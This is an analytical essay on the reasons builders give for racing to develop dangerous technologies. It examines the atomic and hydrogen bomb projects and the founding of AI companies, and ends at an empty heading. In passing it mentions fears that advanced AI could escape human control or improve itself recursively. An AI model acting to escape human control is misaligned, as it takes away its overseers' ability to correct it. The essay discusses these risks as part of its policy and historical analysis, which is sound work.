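# Justifications for joining a race to develop a dangerous technology and their effect on risk perception

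## What it means to join a dangerous race, and the reasons people give

Some people build a technology that they themselves say could cause a catastrophe. They tend to justify this by saying that rivals would build it anyway, or would build it worse. Physicists gave reasons of this kind for working on nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and the heads of companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give them now. Whether or not these reasons are good, they may change how dangerous other people think the technology is.

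Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, is a clear case. In its share-sale prospectus, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its own people share the concern (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Its researchers had already warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Yet in the same prospectus the company stressed that it must keep releasing new models to stay competitive (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better AI systems (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). On that reading,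 Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

According to a public statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised in November 2026, Anthropic warns that such AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

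### Danger, race and joining

A race here means a competition in which each party believes that finishing behind a rival would be very bad, and so sacrifices safety for speed. Two firms that hurry to market without cutting back on safety are competing but not racing. A party may also wrongly believe it is in a race when its rival has stopped or never started, and it will then behave as if the race were real.

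People usually picture a race like this as an arms race, in which two countries spend money on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but whichever stops spending loses the war. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, argued in Time in 2023 that AI may not fit this picture, because the winner may be the AI itself. If so, the party that rushes loses along with everyone else. Whether a party benefits from racing then depends on facts that are easy to miss when the situation is called a race: how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect the others, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger grows when another party speeds up, and how rivals respond.

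Believing that a technology is dangerous, believing that there is a race to develop it, and deciding to join that race are separate, though people often conflate them. The danger depends on the technology, while the existence of a race depends on what other people believe and do. Joining is a choice that neither belief settles. An investor may believe there is a race but see little danger in the technology. A researcher may think the technology is very dangerous but expect rivals to accept a treaty instead of racing. Another may believe in both the danger and the race, and resign rather than take part.

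Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees both the race and its danger, and stays in it. In June 2026, Clark compared the situation to a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, agrees that there is a race and calls it a recipe for the worst outcomes, but draws a different conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) insisted that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation shapes the market incentives that drive the companies.

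Ways of joining also differ in scale. A government can start a weapons programme, a founder can set up a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable AI systems of its time), and an engineer can take a job there. A reason that justifies taking the job may not justify founding the company.

### Six justifications

The *replacement argument* is that if we do not build it, someone else will, so abstaining changes nothing. Elon Musk, who had once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", made this argument in June 2025, after starting an AI company. He said AI development was "happening whether I do it or not", and that one could be a spectator or a participant. The remark appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues against building superhuman AI at all.

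The argument works only if the "someone else" is able to build the technology, wants to, and would not be stopped by any law, treaty or example. Ability is the easiest premise to grant for a single engineer, because another engineer will take the job. It is harder to grant for the leading company, which is about to do something nobody has yet done. Timing also matters. If the rival would finish two years later, staying out delays the technology by two years, which is worthwhile when the safety work is unfinished. Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that staying out is useless, and a reason to join has to come from elsewhere. Musk gave one when he said that even if the outcome were bad, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

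The *better-hands argument* does give a reason to join the race, which is that the technology is coming and it is safer if a careful party builds it before a careless one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies a good deal on its main premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

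That much is plausible, but the argument has other premises. The careful party must be more careful than the others, and must stay so while racing. Finishing first must give it a useful advantage, such as a lead long enough to spend on safety. Its entry must not make the others go faster. Care must also be enough, because if nobody knows how to control the technology, even the most careful builder will fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In Time, Grace uses an analogy to challenge the premise that entering the race won't speed up the others. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could walk across, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint and that they can sprint more carefully than he would, and Bob can reason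 the same way.

According to the *access argument*, one must build or hold the most advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026) called this the central paradox of Anthropic's offer to investors: the company says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, while more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways. The argument assumes that the dangerous behaviour does not show up in weaker systems that anyone can study, that outsiders could not get access by contract or by law, and that safety knowledge grows faster than the danger each new system brings. It does not require being first or selling the product, since a laboratory could hold an advanced system and study it without racing to build the next.

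The *influence argument* is that only leading participants can shape industry norms and government policy. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's size will help to steer the industry, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its competitors have to compete on safety too. The argument works only if rivals copy the caution along with the capability, if outsiders such as scientists, courts and voters could not have the same effect, and if the company still wants the same rules once it has investors and a lead to protect. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic has failed to meet this last condition by lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, as Constantin reported.

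The *benefit argument* accepts the danger and weighs it: the expected good outweighs it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *B* the value of the good outcome and *L* the loss in the bad one. Building beats never building when

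(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*.

Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. At those odds the good outcome has to be worth more than a ninth to a third of what the catastrophe would cost. But hardly anyone in the dispute has to choose between now and never. Suppose that waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *q*, and costs *D* in delayed cures and growth. Waiting is then better when

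(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) > *D*.

The harm from delay, *D*, is real, and the death of Amodei's father is an example of it. But if the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, is the end of humanity, even a small drop in risk can justify a long delay. The benefit argument therefore supports building the technology at some point, but supports building it quickly only if waiting would not make it much safer. The argument also assumes that it is morally acceptable for the builder to take the gamble on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

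The last reason is the *rival-state argument*, which says that a hostile country must not get the technology first. It combines the replacement and better-hands arguments and applies them to governments. It depends on the hostile country trying to build the technology, being close to succeeding, and being beyond the reach of any agreement. It must also be possible to beat that country without speeding it up or letting it steal the results. Finally, the argument assumes that the makers can control the system, since otherwise it is no use to their country either. *Making Sense of the Death Race* doubts that this reason moves the people who give it. According to the paper, AI researchers now answer that China would otherwise build the technology first, but that was not the reason given when OpenAI began, and anyone who dreaded both outcomes would at least bring up a treaty. This objection is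 to the speakers' sincerity, and the argument could be sound even if none of them mean it.

### Where the justifications conflict

People rarely give one of these reasons alone. In the September essay, Amodei moved within a few sentences from the benefits humanity would lose, to the authoritarian powers that would gain, to the hope of making companies compete on safety. Several reasons together can be stronger than one, but they can also contradict each other.

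The plainest contradiction is over whether a company's entry changes the outcome. It does if the better-hands argument is right, but not if the replacement argument is right. A defender can reconcile the two by saying that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does, but who builds it first is still undecided. That position is consistent, but the company can then no longer treat the speed of the race as outside its control. If it is important enough to change who builds the technology first, it is probably important enough to change when, by drawing in money and talent and by alarming its competitors.

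The influence argument has a similar problem. A company that can shape government policy can ask for a policy of slowing down, and if that policy would work, then it isn't true that rivals can't be deterred. An important case is the conditional pause, a commitment to stop or slow development if other developers do the same. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and wants the whole industry to do it together. Such an offer makes sense if rivals can be persuaded, but anyone who makes it while believing that rivals will never stop should expect never to have to keep it.

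### How a justification could change the judgement of risk

Risk perception is how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be, whatever its true size. A justification might change it in at least five ways, all of which are still hypotheses. Each has plausible examples, but these are easy to find and so are weak evidence.

*Inference from conduct* means judging what speakers believe by what they do, as when someone reasons that developers who believed their own warnings would stop building. *Making Sense of the Death Race* reports encounters with many people who doubt that AI executives can be serious about the risks they quote. It also raises the suspicion that some executives do not deeply believe their own words. If people judge executives this way, continuing to build the technology undercuts warnings about it. A justification might then *raise* the perceived danger, because it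 explains how a person could sincerely fear the technology and still build it. A doubter would be persuaded by a costly signal, an act that someone who did not hold the belief would be unwilling to take. Giving up a lead in the race would count, but a speech generally would not.

With *suspicion of motive*, the audience looks at what the speaker gains from the warning. VandeHei and Allen noted that critics accuse AI companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours the leading firms. After months of talking to people inside the companies, they disagreed with the critics. Such suspicion probably lowers people's estimate of the danger and their opinion of the company, but it need not make them complacent. The British politician Darren Jones described a debate that ran from fears of "the end of humanity" to talk of "marketing hype", and concluded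 that governments must step in either way, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

*Reassurance* would come mostly from the better-hands and access arguments. A listener who hears that the technology is dangerous but that careful people are in charge of it may remember only the second part. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented even its sale of shares as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. People could feel reassured about one company and more alarmed about its rivals, so a question about "AI" in general might miss the reassurance.

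*Fatalism* goes naturally with the replacement argument. In January 2026, Amodei described humanity as entering a passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Someone who accepts this may still think the danger is large but stop believing that anyone can do anything about it. This is a change in perceived control, and it could reduce support for action without changing the person's estimate of the risk.

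The fifth possibility is *revision of the speaker's own estimate*. People who explain every week why they are right to continue may come to think the danger is smaller, or may keep the same estimate but stop being shocked by it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares AI research with bridge building. Engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe. The comparison is rough, since the bridge figure rests on measurement and the AI figures on intuition, but the paper uses it to show what a profession can get used to. It also offers a rival explanation, that the people who founded AI companies were those who had already convinced themselves it would be fine. In that case, their views would reflect who chose to start the companies rather than a later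 change of mind.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives are the best source for what builders said in private and what they knew about their rivals at the time. They cannot show what would have happened if those people had stayed out, and a secret wartime bomb project differs from a company that sells subscriptions. Company and government documents record the reasons an organisation wants to give officially, but they are poor evidence of belief. A company that sells shares in the United States has to disclose its risks, as Ortutay pointed out, so a frightening prospectus partly reflects legal requirements.

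Moral argument can test whether a justification would succeed if its premises were true, and mathematical models can show which premises it depends on, for example how bad coming second must be before racing is worthwhile. Neither can establish whether those premises are true. A model that assumes rivals never stop cannot be used to determine whether a particular rival would stop.

Testing the five effects on risk perception requires evidence about audiences. Of the kinds of evidence considered here, only experiments can isolate a cause, by giving one group a warning and another group the same warning with an excuse attached. Their usual weakness is that participants know little about the subject and read a paragraph about it with nothing at stake. Public warnings outside the lab have real speakers and real stakes, but so much else happens in the same weeks that nobody can say with confidence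 what changed opinion. Surveys can measure how many people hold a view and whether that number is changing, but they are weaker at explaining why. A single survey of AI researchers cannot distinguish those who revised their risk estimates after joining the field from those who joined because their estimates were already low. Distinguishing them would require asking the same people before and after they took the job.

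## What the archives show about the atomic and hydrogen bombs

Nuclear weapons come closer than most technologies to having a before-and-after record of this kind. Many of the same physicists wrote down their views during the Second World War, just after it, and again in 1949, when the United States had to decide whether to pursue a far larger weapon. They worked first on the atomic bomb, which gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. The hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super", uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and its power has no natural upper limit.

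### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, months after chemists in Berlin had split uranium, he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Einstein told Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb was conceivable, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Szilard thought the weapon was no safer than before. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, attributes his decision to alert Roosevelt to fear that Hitler would have the bomb alone. Belfield also quotes Szilard's recollection of the first chain reaction in 1942, when Szilard told the physicist Enrico Fermi that it was "a black day in the history of mankind".

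Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had a more limited reason. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled thinking of the bomb in February 1939 and trying to push it out of his mind, while worrying that German scientists would not have the same scruples. He began experiments in Liverpool after Germany overran Poland. He reasoned that only the threat of retaliation with another bomb could stop Hitler from using one. On this view, the Allies did not have to finish first, so long as they were not far behind, and their bomb would deter Hitler without anyone using it. The argument would no longer apply without a German bomb to deter. Others rejected the argument from the start. Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born and Lise Meitner refused to have anything to do with the bomb.

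The German bomb programme that the Americans feared barely existed. German physicists studied a bomb, but in June 1942 the Nazi leadership decided against a large effort. According to Belfield, the physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of materials and labour. Speer also wrote in his memoirs that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, could not guarantee that a fission explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, though this story deserves some caution. A participant in the Allied work, writing in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, instead blamed wrong calculations and faulty experiments. Either way, the Germans had given up before the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was properly under way, so the Americans had no German rival for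 most of the war.

How soon the scientists learned that the race with Germany was over depended on where they worked. According to his biographer Stan Norris, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, became convinced of this around the start of December 1944 and tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Rotblat had heard in November from the head of the British team. Yet in June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German achievements "to the last day of the European war". If they described their own state of mind accurately, they went on believing in the race for five months after Groves knew it was over.

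### When the reason lapsed

Rotblat is famous for leaving the bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he traced his first shock to a dinner in March 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat could also see how enormous the American effort was and doubted that Germany could match it, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

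Rotblat's account of why he left the bomb project is probably too simple. He published it forty years later and warned that it omitted personal factors, which he did not consider unimportant. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, relays the argument of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, his wife was trapped in Poland, and the British wanted to calm a quarrel with Groves over French scientists by removing everyone on their team who was not British. He also went on teaching nuclear physics to people bound for Britain's own atomic programme. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, still calls the departure "no less noble" for being more complicated. The news about Germany and the quarrel over the French scientists both came at the end of 1944, so the timing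 does not settle why he left.

Rotblat also reported why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct, and these people wanted to put off any debate about the bomb's use until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He thought most had no scruples and were content to let others decide. This is one man's memory of conversations, and having left the project himself, he had some reason to remember his colleagues this way. Still, none of the reasons he reported involved a rival, and the fear that had brought people to Los Alamos was gone.

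Robert Wilson, who led Rotblat's group, stayed on the project. In the 1980 documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany surrendered, and could not understand why he had not. He said the idea had not been in the air and he knew of nobody who had left. But Rotblat had left his group less than five months before the surrender. Wilson may have forgotten, or may never have known why Rotblat left, because the security chief had insisted that Rotblat tell nobody the reason. Rotblat said instead that he was worried about his wife. The people most likely to follow his example therefore had no way of learning his real reason for leaving.

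Scientists in Chicago, whose main work was finished, did reconsider. James Franck and six colleagues wrote in June 1945 that fear of Germany had been the "compelling reason" for building the bomb so fast, but that this did not justify dropping it on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for a treaty. Even if no treaty was possible, they thought the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because the arms race would begin the morning after and a later start would give the country a bigger lead. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, with considerable help from espionage.

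By then the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already decided against them. It concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). It reaffirmed that view on 21 June.

### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

One danger would have harmed the builders along with everyone else. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that his first rough equations suggested a fusion bomb might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations that summer suggested it would not.

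The question comes down to a balance of energy. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse they release an amount of energy *E*, which heats the surrounding air, while hot air loses energy by radiating it away. The reaction spreads only if the gain is faster than the loss. Both depend on particles meeting, so both grow with the square of the density *n*. Let *k*(*T*) measure how readily nitrogen nuclei react at temperature *T*, and *w*(*T*) how strongly the hot air radiates. Then, per unit of volume,

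gain = ½ *n*² *k*(*T*) *E*  and  loss = *n*² *w*(*T*).

The density cancels when one divides the loss by the gain:

safety factor = 2 *w*(*T*) / (*k*(*T*) *E*).

If this number is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured *k* for nitrogen, so Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller assumed close to the worst case, in which nuclei react almost every time they touch. They still found that the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. In the least favourable case it did so by a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature no bomb then planned could have reached. They added that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they called for further work. Their report is from 1946, a year after the first test, but Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, had reached the same conclusion in 1942.

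Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, is often said to have set a numerical limit on the risk he would accept, but there is good reason to doubt the number. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe denied in 1976 that anyone had found such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. The method above yields a ratio of energies and provides no way to convert that ratio into odds of three in a million. Compton's 1956 memoir contains no figure, only the sentiment that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

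That sentiment is easier to believe because Compton wrote something similar at the time. In September 1945 he reported that he and his fellow advisers opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, since "we should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through such a disaster. But by 1947 or 1948 Compton thought that the weapon "should first be in our hands". Galison and Bernstein attribute the reversal to growing hostility between America and the Soviet Union, and nothing suggests that Compton had come to think the bomb less destructive.

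### The hydrogen bomb

Like Compton, Fermi changed sides. He recommended work on the Super in 1944, opposed it in September 1945, urged it again in early 1947 and opposed it in October 1949. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, shifted his position in much the same way. The reversals followed Hiroshima, the failure of talks on international control in late 1946, and the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949.

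Teller's view hardly changed. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that all they could do was delay it by some years. This is the replacement argument, though Teller admitted that abstaining would delay the weapon. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, made a version of the access argument. He said that people study cancer without wanting to catch it, and that in the same way they had to know how terrible nuclear energy could be. He also thought that another test might even be "FUN".

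The argument became urgent after the Soviet test. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon that the Soviets might be ahead, partly because the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements. But Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project and lost his institute by 1946. John Manley, associate director of Los Alamos, admitted that American ignorance of Soviet efforts was "nearly complete", and concluded from this that the laboratory should go as fast as its resources allowed.

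At the end of October the government's Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, a committee chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the odds of success within five years at better than even. All eight members present opposed the all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

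Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They replied to the objection that the Soviets might build one by saying that an American Super would not deter them from trying, and that the United States could answer any attack with its atomic bombs. This reply did not assume that the Soviets would hold back. Oppenheimer made a much riskier claim over lunch that weekend, as Alvarez remembered it, saying that if the United States did not build the bomb, the Soviets would not either. The majority did not make that claim in writing.

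Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately. They called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a conditional pause in which the United States would ask other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could perfect the weapon without testing it and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. If someone broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

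Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both positions. Fermi and Rabi never explained why the United States would need the Super if the Soviets had one, given that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. None of the members explained why they now wanted no work on the weapon after supporting slow work on it since 1947.

One member, Lee DuBridge, later tried to calculate the Super's military advantage. The area a bomb destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys 100 times the area. DuBridge thought that about thirty atomic bombs would be as effective as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use materials that could have made eight atomic bombs, and after allowing for other costs, he estimated that it would do only two or three times as much damage as atomic bombs for the same cost.

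Most replies to opponents of the hydrogen bomb were about the Soviet Union. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to President Truman that "a government of atheists" would not refrain on moral grounds. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, reportedly asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The military chiefs said that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon. McMahon asked what the moral difference was between one hydrogen bomb and the 143 atomic bombs that would destroy the same area. DuBridge answered this kind of objection by saying that if America's moral position was already bad, the country should improve it rather than make it worse.

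Acheson's and Strauss's arguments work against an unconditional promise, but they are weaker against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which required trusting the Soviets only for as long as it took to detect a test. The government never tried that proposal. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved the programme after a seven-minute meeting, and in March he secretly ordered preparations for mass production.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint as either a trick or a weakness and gone ahead anyway. He had joined the work in 1948 and believed that a Soviet weapon was vital for the balance of power. His view supports Teller on the replacement argument, but he was a junior physicist in 1949 with no part in Stalin's decisions, so it is an informed guess. It also does not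 show that a Soviet bomb would have arrived just as soon if America had held back. When the government declassified the committee's report, however, Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, judged its opposition basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

The archives also contain evidence against the idea that a scientist who refuses is easy to replace. In March 1950 Bradbury complained that the lack of enthusiasm among scientists like Oppenheimer and Bethe was making it hard to recruit theorists. Julian Schwinger would not come, and Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Bethe told Bradbury that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise", but added that war might change his mind. After war broke out in Korea that June, he agreed to consult on the project, while hoping that the bomb would prove impossible.

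### What secrecy did to the public argument

The public heard little of this. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, and Conant thought the decision would last only if the country accepted it as moral. The secret came out in November 1949, after a senator let it slip on television. Truman then barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the subject. This kept Oppenheimer and Conant from explaining publicly why they opposed the bomb, while Compton and the chemist Harold Urey, who were not advisers, could still argue for it.

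Some of the opponents had not wanted openness. Bethe feared that a public dispute would push the Soviets into a race, and Szilard thought the public would be answering the wrong question. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, often a critic of secrecy, had kept speculation about the hydrogen bomb out of its pages.

A poll around the time of Truman's announcement found 73 percent in favour of building the bomb and 18 percent against, but people were almost evenly divided, 48 to 45, over whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, another poll found 68 percent in favour of seeking international control first and 23 percent against, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. Galison and Bernstein read this as a shift away from the bomb. The March poll came after scientists such as Bethe and Einstein had spoken out, but also after news that the physicist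 Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, so the polls cannot isolate the effect of the warnings. They do show that people could support the bomb while wanting to seek a treaty first and doubting that one was possible.

Censors also limited what people could later learn about the scientists' reasons. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) compared the original with the version published in 1946 and found that officials had removed passages with no technical content. One was a warning that a surprise attack might destroy any chance of international agreement. Officials had inked over another sentence so heavily that Wellerstein did not decipher it until 2014. It appears to read that early, unannounced use might make other nations see America as "a nascent Germany".

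The advisers' report on the Super, which included a proposal for avoiding a race, stayed secret until the 1970s. For twenty years the public knew it largely through the 1954 hearing at which the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance and treated the proposal as evidence about his loyalty. In an excerpt in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, a lawyer presses him on whether he had opposed only a crash programme. "No. It opposed the program," Oppenheimer answers, referring to the majority's statement.

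### Belfield's warning, and how far it carries

Belfield, writing for people who worry about AI, argues that the United States would not have rushed to build the bomb if leading scientists had not called for it and volunteered. Germany was not in fact racing, so the scientists mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, and into Stalin's lifetime. Daniel Ellsberg and other American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Belfield fears that people who understand the dangers of AI could come to support a crash programme because they wrongly believe that China has one. He recommends checking whether a race really exists and being wary of demands for secrecy, and he advises experts not to give up their power too easily.

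The claim about a decade is the weakest part. Einstein's letter at first led to only a few thousand dollars for research, and Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. It is hard to say how much later the bomb would have come without Szilard.

One reader thought the essay was affected by hindsight, because going ahead was the right decision when there was a real chance that Hitler would get the bomb first. Belfield largely agreed, writing that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", but found it more troubling that the truth about Germany did not stop the work. The archives support him on this last point. Another reader objected that two chosen cases cannot show that people usually overestimate their rivals. The American establishment overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb but underestimated the Soviet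 Union's, and Los Alamos had not expected a Soviet bomb before 1952. Lawrence and Alvarez had poor evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, but there was one. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, and in a later article with Christian Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) he accepted that not every sprint is mistaken or dangerous.

The regrets of those who took part are weak evidence about what they should have done. Einstein and Rotblat were both judging with knowledge that nobody had in 1939. Einstein called signing the letter a great mistake, but added that the German danger gave some justification for it. Rotblat ended his essay by admitting that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

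The comparison with AI has limits too. Governments owned the bomb projects and could have ended them by order, while several competing companies are building advanced AI. A bomb also does its damage when someone decides to use it, whereas many AI developers fear losing control of the system. The worry about igniting the atmosphere is a closer match, but physicists could calculate that worst case, and nobody can do the same for AI. Fermi and Rabi's plan would also be harder to apply to AI. An American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive debris over the Pacific, but training an AI model leaves no trace that obvious. Belfield suggests monitoring a rival's computing power, spending and researchers instead.

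## How AI companies have explained their decision to build

Some private papers written by the founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, became public through a lawsuit between two of the founders. These papers are better evidence of the founders' reasons than a press release because they weren't written for the public. For the other companies, there is little evidence beyond what they and their leaders chose to publish.

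### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and sketched a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world while its staff earned start-up pay. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email.

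Altman used the replacement argument to argue that AI would be built anyway, and the better-hands argument to argue that someone other than Google should build it. He did not say what was wrong with Google, but Musk did in an email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. Musk complained of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" at DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. He feared that its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, could create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work.

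Musk's worry about Demis Hassabis was more about power than carelessness. Whichever laboratory won the race could take every precaution and still give its owner far too much control. When Musk wanted control of OpenAI in 2017, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him in an email, indexed by Tech Emails, that they shared his worry about Hassabis but also did not want a structure in which Musk himself could become a dictator.

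By June 2015, Altman had a plan for a laboratory whose mission was "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. He also had a letter calling for regulation. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed releasing the letter after the laboratory was under way, with a message that "now that we are doing this" he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He suspected that more people would support the letter after its release. Musk answered, "Agree on all". The proposal could be an early form of the influence argument, which holds that people listen more to those who build a technology than to those who don't. It could also mean that Altman didn't want a debate about constraints before the laboratory was under way.

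OpenAI's founding announcement, in December 2015, was gentler and did not mention Google. The founders wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In an email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, Brockman had written that he hoped to enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

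The founders' case for OpenAI would have failed if Google had turned out to be a trustworthy builder, if OpenAI had come to resemble the company it was meant to replace, or if a second serious laboratory had made everyone go faster. They named none of these as a reason to stop. OpenAI probably did make everyone go faster, though nobody knows how fast Google would have moved alone. Google hurried out a chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI people also founded two more competitors, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, so at least four companies are now in a race that the founders joined to keep Google from winning.

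OpenAI has also become more like an ordinary company. In an email from November 2015, which OpenAI has published, Musk already doubted the nonprofit structure and suggested a standard corporation with a nonprofit alongside it. The company says a nonprofit seemed right at the time but could not attract enough capital. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit. The need for capital is a real constraint, and one would also expect it to gradually weaken a builder's promise to be different.

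### The promise to stop competing

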